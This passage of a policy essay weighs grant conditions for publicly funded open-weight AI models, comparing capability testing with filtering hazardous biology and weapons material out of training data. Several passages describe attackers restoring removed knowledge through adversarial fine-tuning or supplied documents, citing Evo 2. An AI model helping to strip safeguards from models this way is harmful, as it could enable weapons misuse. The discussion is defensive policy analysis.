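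For a research funder, the main weakness of a general law is that it may not cover the funder's own projects. A bill that targets a handful of companies would probably not cover Ai2, just as the EU's systemic-risk threshold does not cover Apertus. Congress could set the threshold low enough to include such projects, but then every university group with a modest model would face the same duties with no funder to pay for the tests. Even a good law would therefore leave some models for grant conditions to cover, mainly small ones in hazardous fields such as virus design.

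### Does a grant condition bind the wrong developers?

A condition on public grants would apply to teams that already publish their data, code and methods, but not to companies that publish far stronger models with less explanation. Those companies' models also have a much larger reach. People download the larger gpt-oss model about nine times as often as they downloaded Apertus in its first year. Chinese open-weight models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, according to the Manhattan Institute.

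Supporters of a condition can reply that public funders would set a norm for others to follow, but there is little evidence that example alone is enough. In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations thought that OpenAI's plan to test its open-weight model before release might set an important precedent. OpenAI did test gpt-oss, but RAND's review suggests that few other developers have followed. Public projects haven't spread full openness, the practice they are best known for, either. Landay sees almost no American or Chinese company coming close to it, although OLMo has shown for years that it is possible.

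Conditions spread when they come with something other people want. The 1976 biosafety guidelines covered company-funded experiments at universities that wanted NIH money. Federal rules on buying synthetic DNA gave suppliers a reason to screen their orders. The Manhattan Institute's proposal would apply the same approach to AI companies by offering them antitrust protection in exchange for independently tested open releases.

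Research grants give a funder no such hold over Meta or Moonshot AI, but government purchasing might. Gottheimer has also proposed barring agencies from using Chinese open-weight models or buying software that relies on them, a restriction based on where a model comes from. A rule that agencies may use only open-weight models with published capability tests would apply to companies in every country that want US government customers.

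Funders have had more success spreading tools than setting an example. Government institutes used the philanthropically funded Cybench to test leading companies' models. A research council that funded a good private biology test could influence developers who never take its money.

The objection is therefore right that a grant condition would do little about open models in general. But it is a weaker reason to exempt a funded project that might itself be dangerous, because a funder is responsible for what it pays for, whatever others release. If the funder pays for the tests, the unfairness to transparent teams mostly disappears, though the delay remains.

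### Filtering the training data instead

A funder could replace the testing requirement with a requirement to remove documents on specified subjects, such as making biological weapons, from the training data. A model trained without these documents has little hidden knowledge of those subjects for an attacker to extract.

The best evidence comes from AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, which found that filtering the training data could be more than ten times as effective at resisting adversarial fine-tuning as defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance. Worst-case tests imitate adversarial fine-tuning, so the finding applies directly to open weights. Anthropic's researchers also found that filtering reduced harmful abilities while preserving useful ones.

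Filtering also happens before training, while the funder still has most of its influence. The Apertus team already filters its data for other reasons, so removing weapons knowledge would add one step to an existing process.

Filters make mistakes, though, and small error rates matter in a huge dataset. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 of Apertus's 15 trillion training tokens is hazardous, or 150 million in all. (The rates in this example are invented.) A filter that catches 95 percent of them leaves 7.5 million behind. If it also wrongly removes 1 percent of the harmless text, the team loses about 150 billion tokens, a thousand times the amount of hazardous material. Much of the lost text would probably be ordinary biology and chemistry, a problem for a project whose researchers want to build medical models. A team can limit the damage by running a first filter that uses little compute, then checking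 the flagged text more carefully.

Filtering also doesn't stop an attacker from giving the model hazardous documents to read, letting it search the web, or fine-tuning it on the missing material. Outside researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 this way, with modest success. Text about cyberattacks is probably harder to filter than text about dangerous biology, because much of what teaches people to break into software also teaches them to repair it. A condition on training data would therefore do little to reduce the risk from coding agents such as those Ai2 is building.

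For these reasons, filtering can reduce the need for expensive tests but cannot replace testing. The best guess of AISI's researchers is that data curation is among the most important ways to reduce the risk of an open release, and that audits with full access to the model are among the most important ways to measure it. For a general-purpose model, a funder could accept a documented filter and a good score on the cheap screen. It could require worst-case fine-tuning tests only for models that do badly on the screen or that work directly with viruses, proteins or toxic chemicals.

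The award would need to specify the subjects to filter, the method and a check on a sample of the filtered data. It should also let the developer keep the list of removed documents private, because publishing it would show attackers which documents to look for. The condition comes too late for Apertus 2.0, which is already in training, and probably for OMAI's first major model. Funders could include it in their next calls for proposals, before the winning teams collect any data.
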